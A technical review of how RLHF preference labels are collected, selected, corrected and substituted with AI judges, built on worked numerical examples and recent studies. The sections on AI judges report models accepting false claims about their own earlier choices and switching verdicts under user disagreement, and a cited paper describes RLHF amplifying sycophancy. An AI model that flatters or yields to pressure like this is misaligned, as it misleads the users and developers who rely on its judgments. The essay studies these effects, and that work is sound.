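Suppose a reward model has two unknown weights, one for detail and one for warmth. Some pairs differ only in detail and the others only in warmth, and the differences in detail are twice as large. If both responses in every pair seem equally likely to be preferred, a label on a warmth pair gives a quarter as much information about the warmth weight as a label on a detail pair gives about the detail weight. How to divide the labeling budget depends on which kind of error the developer wants to reduce.

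| Criterion | What it minimises | Labels on detail / warmth |
|---|---|---|
| D-optimality | The volume of the region of plausible weights | 50% / 50% |
| G-optimality | The largest variance in the predicted gap of any candidate pair | 50% / 50% |
| A-optimality | The average variance of the weights | 33% / 67% |
| E-optimality | The variance of the least certain combination of weights | 20% / 80% |

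None of these criteria accounts for how errors will affect the chatbot. If an error in the detail weight did 16 times as much damage as an equally large error in the warmth weight, the split that minimises expected damage would be 67% detail and 33% warmth, the reverse of the A-optimal split.

### Aiming for an accurate reward model

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that a reward model mainly needs to identify the winner of each pair, which does not require a precise estimate of every gap. Suppose the model estimates one gap as 3, give or take 2, and another as 0.2, give or take 0.5. G-optimality would favour the first pair because its estimate is less certain. But its winner is already clear, while the second pair could go either way. Zhao and Jun's simpler method chooses the pair with the largest value of

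$$\text{margin of error}-|\text{estimated gap}|$$

which is −1 for the first pair and 0.3 for the second.

They prove that this can save many labels in a simplified case with $d$ unrelated pairs, where one gap is a small number $\varepsilon$ and the rest are 1. A rule based on G-optimality needs on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ labels, while theirs needs on the order of $d+1/\varepsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the first rule needs 10,000 labels and theirs needs 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. About half of those 200 labels go to a single pair on which raters split 52.5 to 47.5. If the split is close because people don't care which response they get, it is hardly worth paying to find the winner.

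Zhao and Jun tested the method on HH-RLHF by fitting only the final layer of a reward model. Averaged over 50 runs, the method produced higher accuracy on held-out pairs than five alternatives, including random selection. D-optimality did well early but improved slowly after that. Always choosing the pair with the smallest estimated gap started slowly and nearly caught up. In a simulation, however, that rule did much worse than the others because it used its labels on hard pairs that all depended on the same combination of features, which left the other features uncertain.

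Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, borrow from Swiss chess tournaments, where players meet opponents with similar records. Their method, Swiss InfoGain, ranks possible pairs by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability that one item beats the other, and updates the items' ratings after each round. In simulations with 100 items, it used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to random pairs needed more than 17,500 to outperform it. The researchers report this difference as an 86% saving.

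The information formula cannot explain a saving that large. In this simulation, a random pair already carries about 0.17 or 0.22 units of information on average, depending on which of the paper's two inconsistent descriptions of its rating scale is correct. Replacing every random pair with a perfectly even one would cut the number of labels needed by at most about a third. The rest of the saving presumably comes from how the two methods turn results into scores.

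The simulation also gives each item about 50 comparisons. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) points out that in reward modelling a response usually appears in only one comparison, so the model has to predict its score from its features. A tournament is closer to a public chatbot ranking, such as the one the paper describes, in which 130 models had taken part in an average of more than 26,000 comparisons each.

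### Aiming for a better chatbot

Zhao and Jun leave open how much a more accurate reward model improves the chatbot trained on it. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, choose pairs to improve the final chatbot directly. Because generating text costs much less than human labeling, they propose generating many responses to each prompt and selecting the pairs to compare before collecting any labels. This suits vendors who work in large batches.

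Let $J$ be a chatbot's average true score minus the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Han and colleagues prove that after DPO on $n$ labels, the shortfall from the best possible chatbot is, with high probability and enough data, at most

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\frac{C}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(I\,\Sigma_D^{-1}\big)$$

Here $\Sigma_D$ describes how the selected pairs differ, $I$ describes which differences matter most to the chatbot's behaviour, and $C$ is a constant. The paper also proves a lower bound of the same form. Minimising the trace generalises giving 67% of labels to detail. Unlike most information measures, $\Sigma_D$ does not include $p(1-p)$, so the method does not specifically select close pairs.

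In a simulation with 16 responses to each of 200 prompts, the shortfall was 4% to 44% smaller than with Dope, a method that aims for accurate rankings. It was 58% to 61% smaller than with a one-batch version of ActiveDPO, another selection method. The researchers also trained GPT-2-large on film reviews, with a sentiment classifier providing the reward. They used 175 comparisons, selected either from 1,000 prompts with two responses each or from eight responses to each of 175 prompts. Both selections gave a better trade-off between reward and distance from the starting model than taking the first available comparisons.

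In their largest test, they trained a chatbot on 80,400 or 96,480 pairs selected from the 160,800 in HH-RLHF. GPT-4.1 compared its answers with the dataset's chosen responses, and it beat them more often than a chatbot trained on the same number of pairs from the start of the file did. If the file groups similar conversations together, a random sample would have been a fairer comparison. Both chatbots started from the same model, which is fair to both selections, but that model had already been trained on the preferred response in every pair, including those the method left out. The test therefore does not show that a developer could have done without half of the labels.

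Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, change how the model generates responses. Half of the pairs come from the current model as usual. For the other half, one response comes from a version that exaggerates what training has changed so far, and the other from a version that partly reverses it. With $h_\theta$ and $h_{\text{ref}}$ for the current and starting models' scores for each possible next word, the two versions use

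$$h^+=(1+\beta)h_\theta-\beta h_{\text{ref}},\qquad h^-=(1-\beta)h_\theta+\beta h_{\text{ref}}$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the usual penalty. Feng and colleagues prove that, under the exact version of this scheme, fitting the comparisons moves the model in approximately the direction that most improves $J$. Ordinary sampling does not guarantee this, because the logistic curve flattens when score gaps are large.

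They tested the practical version on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. After a second round of labelling and training, $J$ was −12.30 with PILAF, −13.68 with ordinary sampling and −12.80 with the best alternative. PILAF matched the final scores of the other methods with about 40% less training, which would mean about 40% fewer labels. Generating each pair takes 50% more compute, but this is probably worthwhile because each human label costs a dollar or more.

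*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that an active method gave almost no gain in win rates over random selection, though each cycle took about 20 times as long. The method first picks the prompts on which the model is least certain what to write, then the pairs with the largest predicted score gap. The methods above do the opposite and seek close pairs, so this result is weak evidence about them. The active method did help one fragile model, Gemma-2B. With one of the AI judges, random selection lowered that model's benchmark scores by 9.6 points on average, with wide variation between runs, while active selection left them unchanged.

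| Study | Source of labels | What measured success |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and Jun | Recorded human choices; simulated raters | Held-out human choices; two reward models; a confidence test in simulation |
| Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos | Simulated raters | Known true values |
| Han and colleagues | Simulated raters; a sentiment classifier; recorded human choices | Known true values; the classifier; GPT-4.1 |
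| Feng and colleagues | A reward model | The same reward model |
| Oh and colleagues | AI judges | AI judges; benchmarks |

None of these studies collected human answers to queries that the method had just chosen. The recorded human choices in HH-RLHF came from raters who saw an ordinary mix of easy and hard pairs. Raters who see only close pairs all day may tire sooner or stop reading carefully, and recorded labels cannot show whether this happens.

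### Close pairs and unreliable answers

The value $p(1-p)$ already allows for raters who waver between two almost equally good responses, but not for answers that come out reversed, for instance because the rater misread the pair. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels flip at random, A's observed share becomes $q=\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)p$, and the information in one label falls to

$$I=\frac{(1-2\varepsilon)^2\,[p(1-p)]^2}{q(1-q)}$$

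| Labels flipped | 50/50 pair | 90/10 pair |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 20%, on 50/50 pairs only | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 20%, on both | 0.09 | 0.015 |

When 20% of labels are randomly flipped, a label on a pair that splits annotators 50/50 gives no more information than an unflipped label on a pair that splits them 90/10. The developer cannot see this in the totals, because random flips leave a 50/50 split unchanged.

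The third row shows that the argument depends on where the errors fall. If raters are equally careless with every pair, close pairs become about six times as informative as lopsided ones, up from less than three times. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. This suggests that errors concentrate on close pairs, but disagreement can also reflect real differences in values. A 20% flip rate is plausible because it would account for the 68% repeat rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, though that figure covers all pairs and has other possible explanations.

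Random flips slow learning, and *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports simulations in which noisier labels led to worse reward models. Systematic errors are more harmful. Suppose raters have no view on 10% of lopsided pairs and 60% of close ones, and choose the longer response 60% of the time in those cases. This adds one percentage point to the longer response's share on lopsided pairs and six points on close ones. A developer who selects close pairs therefore needs fewer labels, but length influences those labels more.

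A better selection rule separates the model's uncertainty from the raters'. The Stanford course gives the expected information from a label $y$ about the unknown scores $r$ as

$$H(y)-\mathbb{E}_r\big[H(y\mid r)\big]$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. Suppose the model has narrowed a pair down to two equally likely possibilities: 90% of raters prefer A, or 90% prefer B. It predicts a 50–50 split, but one answer provides 0.53 bits of information about which possibility is true. If the model is instead certain that raters split evenly, it makes the same prediction, but an answer provides none. The first pair is the better query because the model is uncertain while raters can answer clearly. Applying this rule requires a model that knows how uncertain it is, which a single reward model does not provide.

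Some methods also select raters. Liu, Shi and Sun describe models in which the chance of choosing A is $\sigma(b_j\Delta)$, with a higher $b_j$ for a more reliable rater $j$. When the two responses have equal scores, doubling $b_j$ makes a label four times as informative about the gap $\Delta$. But if a model has only one score per response, a rater with unusual values looks unreliable, so selecting raters with a high $b_j$ can save money by removing a minority from the data.

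### Errors in the provisional model

Choosing pairs with a provisional model can preserve the model's mistakes. Suppose the longer answers in the first batch happened to be the correct ones, and the model now predicts that 95% of raters will choose the longer answer in any pair. For two equally good answers of different lengths, $p(1-p)$ is then 0.0475, less than a fifth of the maximum. A program that ranks pairs by this number will rarely select such pairs, even though labels for them would reveal the error.

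Han and colleagues prove that choosing comparisons with a provisional model is nearly optimal if the model is close enough to the truth, but a developer can't directly check whether it is. PILAF did better than ordinary sampling even when Feng and colleagues started from an overfitted model, though their labels came from a reward model that made none of the mistakes people make.

To check the model's predictions, some labels can go to pairs drawn at random from the whole pool, such as 1,000 out of 10,000. Suppose 100 of these pairs compare equally good answers of different lengths, and the model predicts that raters will choose the longer answer 95 times. If they choose it only 60 times, the model is clearly wrong, because the 35-point gap is much larger than the margin of error of about ten points.

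The developer can also reweight the comparisons, as with a reference mix, but needs the probability with which the program selected each pair. Let $a(i)$ be the chance of drawing pair $i$ under the active rule and $u(i)$ its chance under random sampling. With a 10% random share, the selection probability and the weight that restores the original mix are

$$q(i)=0.9\,a(i)+0.1\,u(i),\qquad w(i)=\frac{u(i)}{q(i)}\le 10$$

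The random share gives every pair some chance of selection. The developer has to record these chances when selecting each batch, because the provisional model changes after every batch. Han and colleagues' method already produces sampling probabilities, but it draws pairs without replacement, so a developer would have to calculate each pair's actual chance of inclusion.

Weights are needed even if every rater is careful, because active selection changes the mix of comparisons and so can change the learned ranking. But weighting can cancel most of the saving in labels. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 labels go to random pairs and the active rule draws the rest from the closest 20% of pairs. About 9,200 labels fall on those close pairs, with a weight of 0.22 each, and the other 800 have a weight of 10 each. By the standard formula for weighted samples, the full set is worth about 1,240 equally weighted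 labels, only slightly more than the 1,000 random ones alone.

Weighting also does not fully solve the problem of measuring uncertainty in the final scores. Zhao and Jun's guarantee for their more elaborate method requires new labels for every pair selected in the main rounds, because earlier answers influenced which pairs came next, but they tested a version without this step. Liu, Shi and Sun describe valid inference from adaptively collected preferences as a largely open problem. For now, a developer can test the reward model on the random labels and give up the savings from active selection only if the model fails.

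## Correcting the data afterwards or replacing the raters

Better questions improve only future labels. A developer who already has a million comparisons must use them as they are or repair them. Repairs range from estimating how careful each rater was to overwriting labels that look wrong. A developer can also replace the raters with a language model, which is much cheaper.

### Estimating each rater's reliability

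Many corrections use the rater reliability $b_j$, which multiplies the score gap in the Bradley–Terry model. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) estimates $b_j$ together with the scores, without needing test questions with known answers, and lets it range from −1 to 1. A rater with $b_j=1$ follows the Bradley–Terry model, one with 0 picks at random, and one with −1 tends to pick the worse response. The method estimates reliability from the current scores, re-estimates the scores with more weight on informative raters, and repeats both steps until the estimates converge.

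FactorBT, an older method that the paper describes, assumes that a rater sometimes ignores the items and reacts to something irrelevant, such as screen position. With $g_j$ for how often rater $j$ judges the items, $x$ for the irrelevant features and $v_j$ for her sensitivity to them,

$$P(a\succ b\mid \text{rater } j)=g_j\,\sigma(s_a-s_b)+(1-g_j)\,\sigma(v_j\cdot x)$$

On real data, modelling workers' reliability helped very little. In one dataset, 4,091 workers made 250,249 judgments about which of two faces was older. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model ordered 79.01% of pairs correctly, and the new method 79.21%. On a smaller dataset about the difficulty of reading passages, accuracy rose from 68.0% to 69.6%. The face dataset already excluded workers who had failed easy test questions, so there was less left to correct. When Shejole and colleagues added artificial spammers, up to 44% of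 the workforce, the ordinary model deteriorated badly and the new one much less. Reliability models seem most useful for protecting against unreliable workers.

But preferences, unlike age and reading level, often have no correct answer. Suppose 70% of raters prefer concise answers, 30% prefer detailed ones, and everyone picks their preferred kind 90% of the time. Concise answers win 66% of comparisons, which gives a score gap of 0.66. The reliability model fits the choices better if it gives the minority a reliability of −1. Their votes for detail then count as votes for concision, and the gap rises to 2.2, the same as if everyone preferred concise answers. Reversing the sign of every score and every reliability would leave the predictions unchanged, so the choices don't determine which group is unreliable. Researchers have to make an assumption to decide this, usually that most raters are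 reliable.

Using one number per rater is also crude. Liu, Shi and Sun point out that the number stays the same in every context, although a nurse may judge medical answers well and poems carelessly. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether working conditions also change a rater's state during the job and distort her labels. A fixed number would average out these changes.

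Chatbot users are harder to check than paid raters, because a developer can't slip test questions into their conversations. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, suggest showing each user answers from two models of different strength. Attentive users should favour the stronger model, while careless ones should split evenly. With $\mu$ for the share of attentive choices that go to the stronger model, and $\eta$ for a user's attentiveness,

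$$P(\text{stronger model wins})=\tfrac12+\eta\,\big(\mu-\tfrac12\big)$$

If the stronger model wins 60% of a user's votes, the user may be fully attentive with $\mu=0.6$, or attentive a fifth of the time with $\mu=1$. Cai and Li propose having experts label a few dozen pairs and estimating $\mu$ from those labels to tell the two cases apart.

In their main simulations, training on the 80% of users who seemed most attentive raised the chatbot's win rate over its starting model by one to six percentage points. When both answers came from the same model, filtering made no difference. The simulation used a reward model to make the attentive users' choices, so they all had the same taste. A real user who often prefers the weaker model's shorter answers would look careless, and the filter might remove her.

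### Subtracting length and style

Other corrections adjust for features of the responses, such as length or formatting. A developer estimates the feature's effect ($\gamma$ for length) together with the scores, then leaves that term out when scoring new responses.

The correction removes the effect of everything that goes along with length. Suppose that longer answers gain 0.4 in log-odds because they are more complete and 0.2 because they look thorough. The regression estimates a total effect of 0.6, and a developer who sets it to zero makes the long and short answers tie. But if only the effect of looking thorough were removed, 60% of people would choose the longer answer. Adding a measure of completeness to the regression would help, if the developer had one and it varied separately from length.

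Using a single $\gamma$ also means applying the same correction to every prompt. An extra paragraph is padding in an answer about the capital of France, but it may be the useful part of an answer about a tax form. The developer could estimate separate effects for different kinds of prompt, but would then have less data for each.

### Removing and overwriting labels

Filtering drops suspect labels or raters. Developers have disagreed from the start about whether to do this. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) reports that OpenAI filtered raters by agreement or label quality for InstructGPT, but Anthropic did not do so for the prolific workers it recruited in 2022. Filtering risks removing people for their values, such as the lenient raters in the harm ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues analysed.

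Relabelling keeps the pair of responses but reverses the rater's choice. Movva and colleagues tried this on LMArena, using the refusal feature their method had found there. In pairs where this feature is strong, one response refuses and the other often contains unsafe content. They reversed the labels of up to 1,000 pairs where it was strongest, then trained a reward model on the modified data.

They tested it on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, where random guessing scores 25%. Accuracy rose from 8.9% with the original labels to 46.2% with 1,000 of them reversed. The 37% gain reported in the paper's abstract is in percentage points. Accuracy on the other parts of the benchmark, including mathematics and following instructions, did not change detectably.

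This is a large effect from few labels, but the reward model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong. Visitors may well have preferred the unsafe answers, so the original labels were not necessarily mistakes. A developer who reverses those labels replaces the visitors' preferences with her own policy. That is reasonable if raters are meant to apply the developer's standard, but the dataset then no longer records what LMArena's visitors like.

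The substitution also changes the public ranking of models. When Movva and colleagues recalculated the ranking with the reversed labels, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points on the Elo rating scale, where a 50-point lead corresponds to winning about 57% of comparisons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

### What no later model can separate

All of these repairs depend on some variation in the data. A reliability model compares raters, and a length control compares pairs with different length gaps. If every rater answered the same question, there is nothing to compare. With $\Delta$ for the preference a developer wants to measure and $w$ for the push that the wording gives to response A,

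$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma(\Delta+w)$$

Suppose response A lists practical steps and response B offers sympathy. The underlying preference gap is 0.1 in favor of A, and asking "Which response is more helpful?" adds 0.4. About 62% of raters choose A, the same share as if the underlying gap were 0.5 and the wording had no effect. A million more labels would confirm the total of 0.5, but not how much of it comes from the wording.

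If half of the raters had instead seen "Which response would you rather have received?" and 52.5% of them had chosen A, the developer would know that the two wordings differ by 0.4. She would still have to decide which question measures what she wants to know. Likewise, she can't estimate the effect of a layout, a set of instructions or a payment scheme that never varied.

Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, as the title of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) states. In the example, the simplest explanation is that wording has no effect, which is wrong. A developer could use an estimate of $w$ from another experiment, but she would have to assume it applies to her raters and responses. In the driving game, even the researchers' questions did not always move people towards the intended standard.

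Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove a related result about people who learn by trial and error. Suppose a user repeatedly chooses among several options and perceives half of all failures as successes. An option that works 40% of the time then seems to work 70% of the time, because $0.4+0.5\times0.6=0.7$. If the same distortion applies to every option, the user behaves exactly like an unbiased person whose options really work at the rates this user perceives. An observer who sees only the choices can't tell the two apart, no matter how many choices she sees.

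Intervention can help reveal some biases, but not all. If a user dismisses failures more readily the more confident she is, an observer can make her favourite option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user would give up on it, while the biased one would probably keep choosing it. This test can't detect a user who overlooks a fixed share of successes, because she sees repeated failures just as an unbiased user does. The theorem doesn't transfer directly to rating texts, which is a different task, but varying the wording of a question is a similar kind of intervention.

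Some gaps in comparison data can be filled by asking one more question. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) models the value of each response as a normal distribution with its own average and spread. Doubling every average and every spread leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged, so comparisons alone cannot determine the averages and spreads. They can be determined if the data also includes the chance that a response clears each of two fixed standards. The developer has to ask about those standards separately, because reanalyzing the comparisons cannot supply the answers.

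### How much corruption a reward model absorbs

Wu tested how much bad labels matter by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of HH-RLHF's training pairs, then training reward models on the result. The two models were DeBERTa, with 86 million parameters, and Gemma-2-2B, with 2 billion, both far smaller than the reward models that companies normally use. The swaps added to existing noise, as Anthropic's researchers had agreed with the original labels only about 63% of the time.

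The average score gap between chosen and rejected responses fell by half when about 16% of labels were wrong for DeBERTa and about 33% for Gemma. Accuracy on untouched test labels barely moved at first. These are DeBERTa's results:

| Training labels swapped | Fall in accuracy (points) | Test pairs with a different predicted winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 | 44% |

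The Bradley–Terry model predicts much of this pattern. If 73% of raters prefer A, swapping 16% of labels lowers the observed share to 66% and the score gap from 1 to 0.65, but A still wins. Smaller gaps need not do much harm, because even if every gap shrank by half, the developer could halve the penalty $\beta$ and, under the end-point formula, get the same chatbot. The pairs whose winner changed are more worrying, although two models trained on clean data from different random starts would also disagree on some pairs.

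Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and scored the picks with the model trained on unswapped labels. At 50% corruption, where the labels contain no information, the picks were no better than random. The corrupted model's own scores kept rising as it chose from more responses, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the picks were improving. The corrupted model also tended to give longer responses higher scores.

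When Wu swapped the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the signal nearly disappeared and 40% of predicted winners changed. Swapping the 30% with the largest gaps changed only 23% of predicted winners. Wu attributes this difference to close pairs contributing most to what a reward model learns. If Wu is right, this is a problem for methods that select close pairs to reduce the number of labels needed.

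But the Bradley–Terry model would predict the opposite result. Swapping every label on a pair that splits raters 52 to 48 only changes the split to 48 to 52, while doing the same to a pair that splits them 95 to 5 teaches the model being trained something badly wrong. Wu's description of the method also doesn't specify which model supplied the score gaps. The finding needs replication before anyone relies on it.

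Random swaps are a poor model of a biased question because they leave the more popular response ahead. A leading question can reverse a 48 to 52 split by moving only four raters in a hundred, so the 16% and 33% thresholds don't indicate how much framing bias is safe. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) makes the same point about flattery: if raters lean towards responses that affirm a user's stance, the learned reward favours agreement even with unlimited data.

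Accuracy is even less useful for detecting framing effects than for detecting random errors. Wu did not change the test labels, but in an ordinary project the test labels come from the same question as the training labels, so a reward model that learns the effect of the wording will predict the test labels better.

### AI judges as substitutes

Replacing people with a language model removes fatigue and boredom, but the model still answers a question that someone designed. Wu tested fifteen models, all from 2025 or earlier, on 200 pairs from HH-RLHF. Each model chose a response and explained why. A follow-up message then thanked it for preferring the response it had rejected and asked for more detail, much like the photograph swap in experiments on choice blindness.

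Nine models accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. Unlike Wu's human participants, the models could still refer to both responses and their own explanation. When Wu had them first answer with only a letter and no explanation, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Three other models also accepted the false statement significantly more often, while six still rejected it almost every time.

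Openly disagreeing with the models changed their choices much more often than giving them a false memory did. Wu told the models correctly which response they had chosen, said that the other was much better and asked them to reconsider. The median model switched 91% of the time. People who use AI to label data have no reason to argue with it, so this figure doesn't estimate the error rate of AI labels. But it suggests that a user's strong opinion about which answer is right could sway an AI judge if it appears in the conversation under review. Wu's experiment is too old to show whether current models switch as easily.

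A judge model's age strongly affects how it performs in tests of answer order. The judges with high reversal rates in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* include two models from 2025, GPT-OSS-120b and DeepSeek-V3.1. Judges in that test could not declare a tie. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) compared two judges from 2024 with five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The 2026 judges hardly ever changed their verdict when the answers swapped places.

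The same experiment covered eight *typed decision models*, a new and cheaper kind of judge that returns a probability for each permitted answer without writing any text. The researchers added irrelevant cues, such as a fake citation or a claim that 90% of people prefer one answer. They also sent each original prompt twice so they could subtract changes that happen by chance. Each model failed three to eight of the twelve tests. When the researchers rewrote the better answer in an emotional tone, a typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. All eight models were also sensitive to position.

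These models cost about a thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 language models and gave more consistent verdicts on identical prompts, but they were more biased overall, so consistency is weak evidence that a judge is unbiased. Their probabilities didn't prevent bias either, because a model can be well calibrated on ordinary answers and still react to a sad tone. Both kinds of judge tended to fail on the same prompts, so using one to check the other would miss some errors.

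Developers can cheaply check an AI judge's verdict by asking it to compare the same two responses in the opposite order. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges matched the reference answer on 60% to 69% of pairs when their verdict stayed the same, but on 47% to 51%, about chance, when it changed. Developers can discard the verdicts that change or send those pairs to human raters.

Judges can also be inconsistent when the order stays the same. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that two judges changed some verdicts when given exactly the same input again, even at temperature zero. The same model still won overall in all ten runs. Averaging many verdicts therefore worked for ranking two clearly unequal models, but a reward model learns from individual labels.

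In principle, the wording of instructions matters as much for an AI judge as for human raters. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) uses two prompts that request the same verdict, but only one includes an instruction to think step by step. It reports that GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, had flip rates of 0% to 4% on three knowledge questions and 28% to 46% on three coding questions. An average over all subjects would hide that difference. Running an AI judge under dozens of wordings costs less than one human label, so developers can measure wording effects that would be expensive to measure in people.

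Even if an AI judge applied a written standard with perfect consistency to a million pairs of responses, its verdicts wouldn't show which responses people prefer. To learn that, a developer must compare the verdicts with people's own answers, which depend on how she worded the question.

### Raters who secretly use AI

Some supposedly human labels already come from AI. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), published by 404 Media in September 2026, is the original report on this practice among OpenAI's trainers, whose work includes rating and criticising ChatGPT's responses. Cox spoke to three contractors and obtained internal documents, one of which indicates that the projects can involve more than ten thousand contractors.

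Two of the contractors said people had lost their jobs for using AI. One admitted using it and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which mentioned problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Mercor, which supplies some of the contractors, told Cox that its contracts forbid the practice and that it immediately removes anyone it catches. The sources are anonymous and the report gives no rate, so it establishes that covert AI use happens but not how common it is.

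The internal rules also show how hard it is to detect AI use. They forbid reviewers to use AI detectors, which the rules describe as unreliable, and instruct reviewers to judge the overall pattern instead. Reviewers look for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and work submitted suspiciously fast. Most of these clues require written text, but a rater who pastes two responses into a chatbot and copies its choice leaves only a record of that choice and its timing.

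Copied answers can shift a result because they all lean the same way. Suppose 45% of people prefer A, and a fifth of raters copy a chatbot that always picks A. A's share rises to 56%. The copiers also agree with each other perfectly, so a reliability model may rank them among the best raters. If the dataset were openly AI-labelled, the developer could test the model that labelled it, but here she doesn't know which labels were copied or which model wrote them.

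A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox they had either chosen at random or deliberately picked the worst output. Reliability models suit this case better, because someone who always picks the worst response is as informative as someone who always picks the best, once the model learns to reverse their answers. But a rater who switches between sabotage and guessing has no fixed reliability to estimate, and neither does one who consults a chatbot only for long responses.

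## What a better collection protocol contains

Many of these repairs fail because the developer never varied the question, never showed a rater the same pair twice, or kept no record of who answered. Survey researchers have dealt with similar problems for decades, mainly by planning the collection so that they can find the errors afterwards.

### Preference collection as a survey

D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, argue that RLHF combines survey research with content moderation, because the developer elicits, filters and aggregates people's judgments, and the result determines what a chatbot may produce. They find that current practice falls short as survey research in construct validity (whether a question measures what it is supposed to), in defining the population, and in aggregating and interpreting the answers. It also embeds moderation rules so deeply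 in the trained system that outsiders struggle to examine them.

A developer who acts like a moderator may enforce a rule that most people dislike, but should publish it. If the developer claims instead to have measured what people prefer, they have to show that the measurement works.

*Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data* (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, 2024) applies a standard account of how people answer survey questions. A respondent has to understand the question, retrieve relevant information, combine it into a judgment, and fit that judgment to the permitted answers. Someone rating chatbot responses can go wrong at any of these stages. They may misread "helpful", forget the first response while reading the second, give up on weighing the two, or find no button that matches their view. Survey respondents also tend to skip instructions and rarely click on links to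 definitions, so important definitions belong in the question itself.

The comparison with surveys has limits, because a pollster wants to know what share of a population would give each answer, while a developer wants patterns that hold for new prompts. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter's course for survey researchers, *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (2026), adds that surveys sample rare groups in proportion to their size, while machine learning often oversamples them. A developer who collects three labels per pair can't have a representative sample of raters for every pair and doesn't need one, but her raters as a whole should reflect the population whose preferences she claims to have learned.

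### Five versions of one labelling task

The best evidence that survey design affects trained models comes from a simpler task than comparing chatbot responses. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) randomly assigned 917 people to five versions of a screen for labelling tweets as hate speech or offensive language. All versions used the same 3,000 tweets and definitions, and three people labelled each tweet in each version. The study then trained BERT, a small language model, on the labels from each version and tested it on labels pooled from all five. The measure was balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on tweets with the label and the accuracy on tweets without it. Random guessing scores 50%.

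| Version | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech | Model accuracy, offensive | Model accuracy, hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One screen, tick all that apply | 51.6% | 26.8% | 77.2% | 69.0% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% | 79.2% | 70.4% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive first | 58.5% | 28.2% | 80.2% | 68.1% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive | 54.4% | 33.5% | 79.7% | 70.1% |
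| All tweets for offensive, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% | 79.4% | 69.6% |

The layout changed the share of labels by up to seven percentage points and model accuracy by up to three. The one-screen version produced the fewest labels of both kinds and the least accurate model for offensive language. Kern and colleagues suspect that this version is the most common in practice, because it takes the fewest clicks.

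Accuracy here means agreement with the pooled labels, since nobody has a correct answer for what is offensive. The experiment therefore shows that layout affects the model, but not which layout is best. It also predates today's chatbots, and nobody has run an equally large randomised test of layouts for comparing chatbots' responses.

### Eight steps and the evidence for them

A protocol based on survey practice and the experiments on preference data would have eight steps. In the table, "tested on people" means that researchers have observed the problem, or the step's ability to reveal it, in people's answers, not that the step has produced a better chatbot.

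| Step | Problem it detects or reduces | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| State the target | Raters applying different standards | Theory |
| Pilot the wording in interviews | Questions that people misread | Borrowed from surveys |
| Audit the candidates before labelling | Preferences that the pairs cannot reveal | Theory; audit methods tested on human data |
| Randomise order and wording | Position, sequence and framing effects | Tested on people |
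| Allow "no preference" | Forced guesses | Tested on people, with mixed results |
| Insert repeat items | Unstable answers | Tested on people, in small samples |
| Overlap raters | Disagreement that single labels hide | Theory; tested on people |
| Record everything shown | Effects that nobody could analyse later | Borrowed from surveys; reading records tested on people |

### Stating the target

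Before writing a question, a developer should decide what she wants to measure and in whom. Coyne distinguishes between raters extending the designers' judgment, supplying evidence and exercising authority. This distinction helps her decide what to measure, which also affects how she should combine the answers. A majority vote can be reasonable when raters apply the designers' standard or report a fact. If she wants to describe a divided community, she needs the percentages, which a majority vote discards.

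A project that leaves its target vague can have steps that work against each other. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes a project in which 16 people compared long research reports. The researchers set no fixed weights for the criteria because they wanted to learn how people trade them off. But they admitted only raters who matched the researchers' own answers on at least 80% of 20 practice pairs. Someone who would agree with the researchers on 70% of such pairs has a 24% chance of passing. This test removed careless people if the practice pairs had obvious answers, but if the pairs were close calls, it removed people who weighed the criteria differently, which is what the project set out to study.

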